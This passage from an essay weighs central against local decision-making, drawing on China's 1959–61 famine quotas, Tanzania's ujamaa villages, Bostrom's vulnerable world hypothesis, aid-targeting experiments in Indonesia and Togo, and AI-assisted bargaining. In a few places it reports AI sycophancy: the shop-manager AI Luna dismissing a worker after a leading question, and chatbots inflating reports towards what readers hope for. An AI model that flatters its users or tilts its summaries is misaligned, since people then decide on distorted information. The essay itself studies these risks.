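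The difference matters because districts can help one another. Suppose each district needs 100 tonnes of grain, and a successful district grows 110 while a failed one grows 50. It then takes the surplus from five successful districts to cover one failed district, so the successful districts can feed the others as long as no more than one district in six fails.

| | Districts choose independently | One shared policy |
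|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no district fails | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 16 fail, so that people starve | about 0.001% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 5% |

When districts choose independently, the country goes hungry about once in 100,000 tries, compared with once in 20 under the shared policy. However, some district almost always fails when they choose independently, which looks disorderly and gives a minister who wants to take over a good argument for doing so.

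Independent districts can also recover sooner. The five that failed can compare themselves with the 95 that did not, and copy them. If every district has followed the same policy, officials have no such comparison and can blame the failure on the weather. If the centre takes three years to recognise its mistake, the expected damage is 15 district-years of disaster instead of five.

This arithmetic assumes that a policy which works in one district will work in the next, that news of a failure reaches other districts, and that the centre is no better than the districts at choosing policies. If better experts cut the centre's risk of choosing a bad policy from 5 per cent to 2, the expected number of failures would fall from five to two. Some people would reasonably prefer that, even with a 1 in 50 chance of a national famine.

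A shared AI model could remove the protection that local choice provides without anyone changing the law. Suppose all 100 districts keep the right to decide, but all follow advice from the same model. There is a 4 per cent chance that the advice is wrong and every district fails. If the advice is right, each district still has about a 1 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each district's total risk is about 5 per cent, as before, but they are now much more likely to all fail at once. If half of them used a second, equally reliable model with unrelated errors, the chance of both models being wrong would be only 0.16 per cent, although the chance of one half of the country failing would be nearly 8 per cent.

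Models from different companies may well share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. In Andon Labs' replays, the most advanced models agreed with Luna's dismissal of its worker, but this is only weak evidence of shared mistakes because they may have been right. A government could measure the overlap by testing two models on several thousand past decisions whose outcomes it knows. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 0.25 per cent of cases. If both are wrong on nearly 5 per cent, the second model would catch almost none of the first's mistakes.

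### How fixed quotas starved the better farmland

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) find that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept enough grain for about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that the average person, counting children and the old, needed about 804 to stay alive. There was enough food overall, so some places must have had far less than others.

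By then the state ran the whole food supply. Villagers could not own grain stores, trade grain or move elsewhere, and they ate in communal kitchens. The central government aimed to take all the grain a region didn't need for food and seed. It set each region's quota in advance, based on an estimate of the coming harvest. Finding out how much a region had harvested often took more than a year, so the estimate was usually based on harvests from at least two years earlier. Collectives had to deliver the quota even if that left them too little to eat.

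Meng and colleagues show the effect with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. Harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20% smaller in the other. The government sets its quotas so that all three places get the same amount on average.

| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota in every year | Left to eat, normal year | Left to eat, bad year |
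|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In the bad year, region A starves and region B does not, even though A still grows far more. A's harvest has fallen by 50 tons and B's by only 34, while both quotas have stayed the same. The total harvest is 336 tons, which would have given each of the three places 112 tons if the government had been able to adjust the quotas.

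The real famine had this pattern. Provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates than the others during the famine, though their death rates were much the same in ordinary years. This is odd for a food shortage. It is also the opposite of what one would expect if poor labourers in a market economy could not afford food from elsewhere, which was part of the cause of the Bengal famine of 1943.

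To rule out the possibility that the worst-hit provinces had lied the most about their harvests, Meng and colleagues made their own estimates of each harvest from temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, which nobody had much reason or opportunity to falsify. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. Counties with naturally good growing conditions had unusually few survivors born in the famine years, which fits the provincial result without relying on official death rates.

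Political zeal does not seem to explain the link between productive land and death. Leaders in the productive provinces appear to have pursued the Great Leap slightly less fanatically than leaders elsewhere, whether zeal is measured by steel output, land taken out of grain, attendance at communal dining halls, the scale of the 1957 purges or how late the Communists took the province. When the researchers controlled for zeal, the link barely changed.

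Finally, Meng and colleagues estimated how deaths rose with the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the actual harvest. Where the gap was about zero, the predicted death rate was 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 recorded before the famine. On this basis, the fixed quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They call the calculation crude, and it rests on 19 provinces. It also cannot separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending it back too late.

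Fixing the quotas made some sense, because local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves. If the state takes the same amount whatever harvest they report, they gain nothing that year by lying. Fixed quotas reduced the errors caused by lying, but they also made Beijing slower to respond to bad weather.

After the famine the government kept much the same system but cut procurement from a peak of almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965. No later harvest fell as sharply as that of 1959, so the reform never faced the same test. It was still sensible, because a central authority that cannot learn quickly can leave people a large enough margin to survive its mistakes.

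### What Mao knew

Whether the famine is an example of a well-meaning centre depends on whether Beijing knew about it. To find out, Fan and colleagues examined two decisions about grain. Beijing decided how much to ship out of each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to the villages. By 1959 the officials were selling more back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start to favour the stricken provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing did not know about the famine, although provincial officials did.

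The shipments cannot prove this, because a government that knew about the famine but put cities and exports first would have moved the grain too. The historian Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports from the countryside and still pushed for more grain. In March 1959 he ordered the party to take up to a third of the grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also finds from state archives that the failure was soon evident and that the leadership deliberately ignored it. If they are right, the leaders' indifference explains part of the famine.

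The leaders may also have received reports and not believed them. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the other leaders at a meeting in Lushan. Many of them did not believe that harvests had fallen, or thought that any fall showed the need to enforce collective farming more strictly. Mao had Peng dismissed, which must have discouraged others from reporting bad news. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a general model of this process, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other until better-informed subordinates cannot stop a disastrous policy. The fixed quotas would have hit the productive regions hardest whatever Mao knew, but his treatment of critics probably affected how long the famine lasted.

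### Tanzania's planned villages

Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had gentler intentions. From 1967 his party asked rural people to move voluntarily into communal villages, under a programme called *ujamaa*, or familyhood. The villages were meant to make it easier to provide schools, clinics and help with farming. In 1973 the government made the move compulsory. Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy in Tanzania* lists the harm that the scholar Leander Schneider found: people lost houses and farmland, the upheaval disrupted farming and contributed to a food crisis, and crowding helped to exhaust the soil. Many Tanzanians resented the policy, and some resisted it for a long time.

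In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that plans that seemed rational had caused such ruin because they were not rational or scientific in any meaningful sense. The planners pictured modern farming as large fields of a single crop, tractors and "proper" villages, and they believed that the world was heading that way. Scott compared this belief to a religious faith, almost immune to contrary evidence. On his account, better statistics would not have saved the policy, because the planners would have judged a village by whether it matched their picture.

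In *Self-Reliance and the State*, Lal (2012) argues that this explanation, which many scholars have adopted, is too simple. The fault it identifies is common to all modern development projects, so it leaves out what Tanzanians believed and when. It treats an African programme as a poor copy of Western ones, although Nyerere's party drew on local ideas about parasites and idlers and looked to China as a model. It also treats the state as one actor with one plan. Drawing on interviews with elderly villagers in the south-eastern region of Mtwara and on official archives, Lal describes a government with conflicting aims, which promised services while telling villages to rely on themselves.

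Lal does not deny that the policy failed. The criticism counts against using Tanzania as proof that any ambitious state must go blind in the same way. But a divided state can still make the same mistake everywhere. The 1973 order, more than the ideals of 1967, took away people's chance to stay where they were if they thought the new village was a bad idea.

### Whether AI can repair the feedback

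A central government can now use satellite images and software to estimate a harvest within days, without asking local officials. During the Great Leap Forward, Beijing needed more than a year. Meng and colleagues built a formula from weather, soil, land and population that explained 93 per cent of the variation in official grain output outside the Great Leap years. A similar formula, used in November 1959, might have shown that a fixed quota would take too much grain.

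The formula has a weakness, though, which its makers acknowledge. It assumes that a given amount of land and labour yields the usual amount. If the government has sent the farmers to make steel, the formula will predict too large a harvest. It would have detected a drought well but could easily have missed a disaster that the government caused. Satellite images of the crop would be better at detecting both.

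Farrell and colleagues doubt that AI will give autocrats a more accurate picture of their societies. They argue that a government's ideology affects which data it collects, what it tells the software to aim for and how it reads the results, so that leaders end up seeing their own prejudices repeated. Policing is one of their examples. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police made 60 of last year's 100 arrests in one of them. If software allocates patrols according to past arrests, and arrests are proportional to patrols, the split will be 60 to 40 every year and will seem to confirm that one neighbourhood has more crime. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the people in the over-policed neighbourhood can complain in public, sue or vote.

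AI can also destroy information by silencing people. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2013 study which speculated that China had been slow to delete online complaints because its leaders learned from them. Software that deletes complaints within seconds would deprive leaders of that information, unless the government kept private copies and had a language model summarise them. The summaries would be useful until people noticed that complaining was useless or dangerous and stopped.

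The essay's best evidence is the online disease-reporting network that China built after the 2003 SARS outbreak, which was supposed to bypass local officials. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use the network. They punished the doctor who had raised the alarm and kept reporting "no new cases" until important political meetings were over. The technology was adequate, but it depended on data entered by people who had something to hide.

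*Spirals of Delusion* predates today's language models, and its premise that algorithms were unlikely to change people's political opinions is out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI more persuasive than elite debaters. The argument about distorted data does not depend on that premise and has newer support.

Anastasopoulos and Lian, writing in April 2026, point to the health codes that China used during the pandemic, which turned green, yellow or red and determined where a person could go. In 2022, customers of failing rural banks in Henan planned to travel to a protest, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. Anyone in Beijing who read the system's data would have seen these customers as infection risks. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control for a long time and then suddenly let go. This happened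 with zero Covid after the street protests of late 2022, which finally gave the leaders feedback.

They also argue that better AI can never solve the problem, because any system that predicts who is dangerous must either flag more innocent people or miss more real threats. Any given system does face that trade-off, but a better one can reduce both errors at once. Their point about fearful people and self-interested officials, which applies much more to opinions and loyalties than to wheat, is harder to answer because more computing power does not make anyone more honest.

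### Models that omit or flatter

Language models add to the risk of error, even for a centre that wants the truth, because censors may have removed relevant facts from the training data. Tests by Ryan and colleagues suggest that some Chinese models are already censored in some way. An official who asks a model trained on censored data why a province is restless could get a fluent answer that omits the main grievance. A frightened subordinate would at least know about the grievance he left out, whereas the model would have no information about it.

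The other risk is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. The AI shop manager Luna may have shown it when a leading question from its owners led to a dismissal. If ministries use such models to summarise reports at every level, a slight bias towards what the reader hopes for could build up on the way to the top without any official lying. If four successive summaries each inflate the size of a harvest by 10 per cent, the leader will read about a harvest 46 per cent larger than the real one.

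Flattery is easier to detect in a model than in a person. An office can give a model the same evidence twice, saying once that the leader favours a plan and once that he opposes it, and compare the two assessments. It can repeat this a thousand times in an afternoon, and the model will have no memory of the earlier questions. No one could have tested Mao's provincial secretaries this way, because they would have remembered the earlier questions and feared for their jobs. The office still needs someone willing to tell the leader that the model rates his plan well only when it is told that he favours it.

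## When central decisions serve people better than local ones

When districts decide for themselves, one district's mistake isn't imposed on the others, but their choices can conflict. Suppose two neighbouring farming districts each choose when their school summer holiday starts. Families want it to begin with the harvest, which comes at a different time in each district and each year. But the districts share school buses, and some families have children at schools in both, so people also lose out if the two holidays start in different weeks.

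Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, distinguish adaptation, which means fitting each decision to local conditions, from coordination, which means fitting decisions to one another. They were writing about companies. For example, a multinational that sells the same design everywhere saves on production but loses customers whose tastes differ from the average.

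### One holiday or two

Some invented numbers show how the two aims trade off. Let c₁ and c₂ be the dates, in weeks, when the two harvests begin, and let d₁ and d₂ be the dates when the holidays begin. The total loss is

loss = (d₁ − c₁)² + (d₂ − c₂)² + β × (d₁ − d₂)².

The first two terms measure how badly the holidays fit the harvests. The last measures the gap between the holidays, and β sets how much that gap matters. Let β be 0.5, and let the harvest dates vary independently with a variance of 1, so each harvest is typically about a week early or late.

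Suppose that one year the first district's harvest comes a week early and the second's a week late. If each district times its holiday to its own harvest, the holidays start two weeks apart and the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. If a central office makes both start on the usual date, there is no gap, but each holiday misses its harvest by a week and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. An office that knew both harvest dates could start the first holiday half a week early and the second half a week late. The two misfits would then add 0.25 each and the one-week gap 0.5, for a total loss of 1.

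Purely local choice loses 1 on average. A uniform date also loses 1 if the office sets it each year at the midpoint of the two harvests, but a date that never changed would lose 2, because in some years both harvests are early. A perfectly informed centre loses only 0.5.

In practice, the centre has to estimate the harvest dates. If its estimates have an error variance of e and it treats them as exact, it loses 0.5 + 1.5e, so it beats local choice only when e is below one third. If it knows how unreliable its estimates are, it can do better by staying closer to the usual date, and it then beats local choice as long as e is below one half.

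### Districts that talk to each other

However, it is unfair to compare the centre only with purely local choice, because the districts can telephone each other. If both tell the truth and each bears half the loss from the gap, they will close a third of it and lose 0.56 on average. Closing half would be best, but each district ignores the loss that falls on the other. To do better than the districts, a centre that took its readings at face value would need to keep e below about 0.04.

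Local representatives may not tell the truth, however. In Alonso and colleagues' analysis, representatives of districts, or of divisions of a company, exaggerate when they care more about their own side and nobody can check what they say. A representative whose harvest is a week early knows that the centre will compromise, so he wants it to believe the harvest is even earlier.

Their formulas show how much he would like to exaggerate. If β is 0.5 and he cares only about his own district, he would ideally have the centre believe the harvest is 1.2 weeks early and his neighbour believe it is 6 weeks early. He has less reason to exaggerate to the centre because it cares about both districts. If β rises to 4, the figures become 1.7 and 2.5 weeks. The gap then matters more, so the centre pays less attention to local conditions, which gives him more reason to exaggerate to it. The neighbour becomes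 keener to match his date and needs less persuading.

Listeners know this and discount what they hear, so only rough information gets through, such as "early" or "very early". The table applies the formulas to the two districts with β = 0.5, assuming that harvest dates are spread evenly over a fixed range.

| Weight each district head gives his own district | Average loss if the districts talk, then decide | Average loss if the centre listens, then decides |
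|---|---|---|
| 50% (impartial) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100% (selfish) | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In this example it hardly matters who decides. Districts that ignore each other lose 1, so most of the gain comes from talking and taking their neighbours into account.

Alonso and colleagues prove that if each manager gives his own side less than about 61 per cent of the weight, leaving decisions with the managers is better however much coordination matters. Central decisions are better only when the managers are more biased than that and coordination is also important enough.

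Alfred Sloan ran General Motors in roughly this way. In 1923 he set up a committee in which engineers from the company's divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept their authority. But the divisions had a common owner that could replace their managers, so General Motors is weaker evidence about independent towns or countries.

AI could change this comparison, because a centre that estimates harvest dates from satellite images does not depend on what the districts report. But the districts can look at the same images, which leaves them less opportunity to mislead each other. The model also assumes that the centre cares equally about everyone, which a real centre may not.

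### Where decisions have to fit together

The case for the centre depends heavily on β. In the holiday example, a centre that takes its readings at face value beats purely local choice when

e < 2β²/(1 + β).

| Importance of the gap (β) | Loss under purely local choice | Loss under one date at the midpoint | Loss under an informed centre | Error variance the centre can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
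| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 18 |

The centre needs less local knowledge as coordination matters more. It has to know local conditions almost perfectly to be any use when the gap hardly matters. When the gap matters a great deal, one date for everyone is nearly as good as the decisions of a perfectly informed centre. Even a date that never changed would lose only 2, compared with 20 under local choice.

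Shared infrastructure often fits the bottom row. Two railways that meet need the same distance between the rails, and almost any sensible distance will do. Once somebody has fixed it, each railway can choose its own trains, fares and timetable. An electricity grid needs more continuous control because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, but its operator can keep the two matched without deciding what anyone uses the electricity for.

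Epidemics create a different problem, since the harm from one district's decision falls partly on its neighbours. Suppose closing a cattle market during an outbreak costs a district £10 million and prevents £7 million of losses at home and another £7 million next door. Neither district will close its market alone. If both close, each pays £10 million and avoids £14 million, so a central order to close makes both better off. Two districts could also agree to close together, but with fifty districts, some would be tempted to stay open and let the others bear the cost.

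The power to give such an order is of little use if nobody reports the outbreak. China's central government had the authority to act and a network designed for reporting outbreaks, but local officials in Wuhan still kept quiet.

With pollution, the total matters more than whether everyone does the same thing. If one factory can remove a tonne of a pollutant for £30 and another for £200, it is cheapest for the first to do most of the cleaning. A government can achieve this without knowing either figure by charging £50 for each tonne emitted. The first factory cleans up, the second pays, and the government only has to set the charge.

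Countries have no government above them to set such a charge, but they sometimes solve shared problems by agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the example of CFCs, industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and that countries phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Efforts to reduce greenhouse gas emissions had done much less when he was writing. Far more people benefit from emitting greenhouse gases than benefited from CFCs, and each country gains by letting others bear the cost of cutting emissions.

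### Weapons that anyone could make

Bostrom's paper makes the strongest case for central power. It is mainly about technology so dangerous that ordinary coordination would fail. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless something unusual prevents this.

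Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might try to destroy a city whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them tried once and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 attempts would still succeed. To keep the number to about one, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent.

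He finds that none of the milder remedies would be enough. Secrecy fails because other scientists make the same discovery. Governments can restrict access to uranium, but glass is too common to control. Threats do not stop people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands.

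The remaining option is to watch everybody. In the system Bostrom imagines, each person wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers look at anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He adds that a public that had already lost a few great cities would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be in prison.

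Policing individuals does not help when governments are the danger. Bostrom imagines weapons that let whichever country attacks first escape almost unharmed, which gives each country a reason to strike first. He also imagines a much worse form of global warming, in which millions of slightly harmful actions add up to a catastrophe. He thinks a gain of under 1 per cent of annual income could be enough to tempt half the world's people into such an action. Both cases call for a body that can make governments comply.

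Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing, global governance or both. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

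Waiting for proof is also risky, because a system for watching everyone would take years to build and the warning might come only days before the first attack. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance, leaving most of it switched off, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. He admits that this would make tyranny easier.

### Objections to the vulnerable world argument

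The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared how many people different weapons could kill for a given price and found assault rifles and nuclear weapons about equal. This is a good reply to anyone who says the danger is already growing, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden discovery. A trend up to 2018 also cannot show what one person might do with AI that designs pathogens.

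Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law". People can find an extreme scenario to support almost any policy, and they can also find ones in which a world government does something terrible. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the disadvantages of stronger government, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson thought researchers should look just as hard for disadvantages that nobody has noticed yet.

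Bostrom lists some of the known risks of world government. If a harmful ideology captured one, the government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Everyone would then share the same mistake, and there would be no other country to copy.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that repression may create the people Bostrom fears. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens, and by Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk only slightly. The increase would matter more if the surveillance ever broke down.

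Ćirković would rather have experts map which inventions lead to which others, so that governments could identify the ones that would by default destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. The map would give some warning, but the most surprising inventions would be the hardest to place on it, and attackers could also use it to find dangerous inventions.

The case for Bostrom's conclusion depends on quantities nobody can estimate well. Suppose worldwide surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 5 to 1 per cent and raised the chance of a lasting world dictatorship by 5 percentage points. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how much worse devastation would be than the dictatorship, and small changes in the figures could reverse the answer.

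Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only a narrow kind of central power. He asks for the ability to stop actions that nearly everyone condemns and to settle international disputes that could end in catastrophe. Neither requires a centre that assigns jobs or plans production. He also suggests starting with smaller measures. For example, governments could require laboratories to buy their DNA from a few closely monitored companies, instead of letting any laboratory own a machine that makes it to order.

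### Choosing who gets aid

Most government decisions are more ordinary, such as which families should get a benefit, and researchers have tested central methods against local ones for making them. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, where the government gave poor households a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The researchers randomly assigned the method for picking recipients in each neighbourhood.

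In a third of the neighbourhoods, government surveyors recorded what each household owned, and a formula used the answers to predict how much it spent. In another third, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents met and ranked the households, and surveyors then checked the poorest. The researchers had surveyed 5,756 households beforehand about their actual spending. They counted an error whenever a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day got nothing, or one above the line got the money.

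| | Government formula | Residents' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 |

The formula was slightly more accurate than the meetings, although the difference only just reached the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the extra mistakes at the meetings concerned families near the poverty line, and the meetings were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. In a simulation of a larger programme that paid about $10 a month, the formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent, and the meetings to 32.0 per cent. The mixed method cost the most and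 was no more accurate than the meetings.

Local choice could let powerful residents take the money. To test this, the researchers invited everyone to some meetings and only local leaders to others. The error rates were the same. At meetings open to all, leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the money than under the formula. But only $3 was at stake, and a larger benefit might have tempted them more to cheat.

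Fatigue did more harm. The researchers randomised the order in which residents considered the households. Residents judged the early households more accurately than the formula did, but their judgement got worse as the meeting went on.

The other reason for the difference is that residents had their own idea of poverty. They considered a widow poorer than another person who spent the same amount, apparently because she had less chance of earning. Their rankings were also closer than the formula's to people's own assessments of how poor they were. If the aim is people's welfare, some of the residents' apparent errors may have corrected for things that spending doesn't capture. The ranking on the government's measure depends on treating current spending as the correct definition of poverty.

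The study's design favoured the meetings, because the researchers fixed the number of recipients in each neighbourhood in advance and the formula could not move money from richer neighbourhoods to poorer ones. If it could have, its advantage would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 3. A central office with comparable data can tell whether the tenth-poorest family in one street is poorer than the tenth-poorest family in another town, while residents can only rank their own neighbours.

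People can also select themselves for aid. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports a later trial in 600 Indonesian villages that compared the government formula with a system in which people had to apply. The applicants who received aid were poorer than the people the formula chose, and the application system cost less to run. A family with a good income has less reason to spend a morning applying for a small benefit, so the government learns something from who applies that it cannot learn from a list of possessions.

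During the Covid pandemic, Togo's government had to find poor people quickly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) evaluated its solution in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The working-paper version, *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance*, explains that the team used a traditional survey to learn who was poor, then trained a program to recognise the patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The program then ranked other phone users, and the government used the rankings to pay out millions of dollars.

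Compared with choosing recipients by where they lived, the program left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer of the people who should have received money. Choosing whole areas is a crude method, so this does not show that phone data would identify recipients better than a village meeting would. The program could not rank anyone without a phone, a group that probably includes some of the very poorest. Once people learn that phone use affects their payments, some will change how they use their phones.

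A widow at an Indonesian meeting could explain why she needed the money, while a Togolese woman who received nothing because of how she used her phone would have found it much harder to know what to say. The Indonesian evidence suggests that this matters to people. Satisfaction was just as high when only leaders attended the meeting, and it did not depend on how closely the final list matched the formula's list. Alatas and colleagues infer that people may have valued knowing that the decision was made locally, although residents also wanted fewer changes to the meetings' lists.

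### When the supervisors are the problem

Central rules often exist to stop local officials from stealing. In the Pakistani province of Punjab, officers buy supplies for public offices, and monitors have to approve the purchases. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to transfer some authority from the monitors to the officers. Their experiment covered 600 officers in 26 districts and also tested performance bonuses.

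Giving officers more autonomy reduced the prices they paid by 9 per cent without reducing quality. The saving was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on prices overall, but lowered them where the monitor approved purchases promptly.

The monitors are meant to solve a principal-agent problem, but as Bandiera and colleagues point out, they create a second one because they have interests of their own. Taking decisions away from the officers makes sense only if the monitors are more trustworthy or more diligent. In a province with honest monitors and corrupt officers, the same reform might have raised prices.

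VoxDev's *Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon in the fight against corruption* warns that giving officers more freedom might attract dishonest applicants over several years. The experiment could not measure this risk because its officers already had their jobs. The article suggests strict audits after each purchase instead of approval beforehand. Audits can still catch theft without delaying an honest officer who needs to buy paper before the office runs out.

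*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a rule that officials should treat everyone alike. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of industrial plants (960, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspections at randomly selected plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too.

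A ministry that counted inspections and citations would have judged the reform a success, because plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But they obeyed the standards only slightly more often.

This was probably because the regulator had already been choosing its targets sensibly. Without the rule, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure comes from simulations using a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less direct than the result on compliance.

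Gujarat's regulator still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The regulator is a state body with power over private factories, so the result supports letting officials use their judgement rather than follow a fixed rule, but it does not show that factories or towns should regulate themselves.

### Far from the capital

China has provided a test of Hayek's idea on a much larger scale. The state owned thousands of industrial firms and transferred control of some of them from higher levels of government to lower ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, found that a firm was more likely to be transferred if it was further from the government that oversaw it. Distance mattered more where communication was harder and where firms' performance varied more.

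One would expect this if officials knew less about distant firms and were aware of it. It also fits the evidence from China, where elected village leaders kept more authority if their villages were further from the county seat. The study explains the government's choices but does not show that the firms did better afterwards or that their workers lived better. Local officials may also have wanted control of firms for their own reasons.

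Distance made less difference, however, for firms in strategic industries that the central government oversaw. The government seems to have kept these firms even when they were hard to supervise, which suggests it was willing to accept some inefficiency in exchange for control.

### What AI changes in these results

None of these studies used today's AI. The findings about distance are probably the least applicable to it, because they depend on how hard it is to learn what is happening far away. Cameras, sensors and language models that read every report make a distant factory nearly as easy to watch as one across the street. If Huang and colleagues are right about the cause, easier communication will weaken the case for local control even where local managers are as capable as before.

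The Indonesian formula would also be better now. It used a short survey of possessions, while a modern system could draw on phone records, satellite images and an interview with each family. Such a system could not remove all the errors, partly because the researchers' measure of spending was imperfect. A government could also train a model on the residents' rankings instead of on spending. The model would then reproduce their idea of poverty, including their concern for widows, without requiring them to attend a long meeting.

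The model's list might be as good as the residents' own, but they would no longer have made it. If they were satisfied mainly because they knew the decision was local, their satisfaction would disappear. A trial could test this by using the same model-made list in two groups of villages and letting only one group meet to change it. If the group that met complained far less but changed hardly any names, the meeting would be valuable mostly because it gave people a say.

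AI could either weaken or strengthen the case for letting Punjab's officers make their own purchasing decisions. An AI that approved purchases within a minute would remove the delays that made autonomy so valuable, and the 9 per cent saving might shrink or vanish. But the same AI could audit every purchase afterwards, which would make it safer to let the officers decide. A government that wanted to keep control would use AI for approvals, but the experiment gives no reason to think that this would be cheaper than using it for audits.

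In Gujarat, the regulator could use data from sensors in factory chimneys to decide which plants to visit, and software might choose better than an experienced official. Factory owners would then have a reason to tamper with the sensors, so somebody would still have to check the plants in person. The system could also still reward the wrong thing. If the software were designed to maximise citations, it could easily repeat the failure of the random inspections at a faster pace.

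The experiments were also narrow in scope, which better technology does not change. Each altered one decision and left the rest of people's lives alone. An Indonesian family that lost $3 because of a formula could still complain to the neighbourhood head, vote in the next election and look for work where it liked. Nobody has tested what happens when the office that ranks families for aid also assigns their jobs and housing, so that a family that annoys officials over one of these has to fear the consequences for the others.

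## Decentralised coordination with AI

The two districts with clashing school holidays could get most of the benefit of coordination from one telephone call. Fifty districts would need 1,225 calls for every pair to talk, and the residents of a town of 100,000 would need about 5 billion. When talking takes too long, a government often sets one rule for everybody instead. AI could make these conversations take much less time and effort.

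### The cost of making a deal

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict with a private deal. Transaction costs often prevent such deals. These are the time and money needed to find the other party, agree on terms and enforce them.

Take a band that rehearses in a garage until midnight. The last two hours are worth £30 to the band and cost the woman next door £50 in lost sleep. If the band has the right to play, she could pay it £40 to stop at ten, and each side would be £10 better off. But if meeting, haggling and writing down the agreement takes each side an hour that it values at £15, the bargaining costs £30 to achieve a gain of £20. She puts up with the drums. A deal is worth making only when

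harm − benefit > cost of bargaining.

If AI agents could do the bargaining for £1, the deal would go ahead.

| | Bargaining costs £30 | Bargaining costs £1 |
|---|---|---|
| The band has a right to play | Drums until midnight | Quiet, and she pays about £40 |
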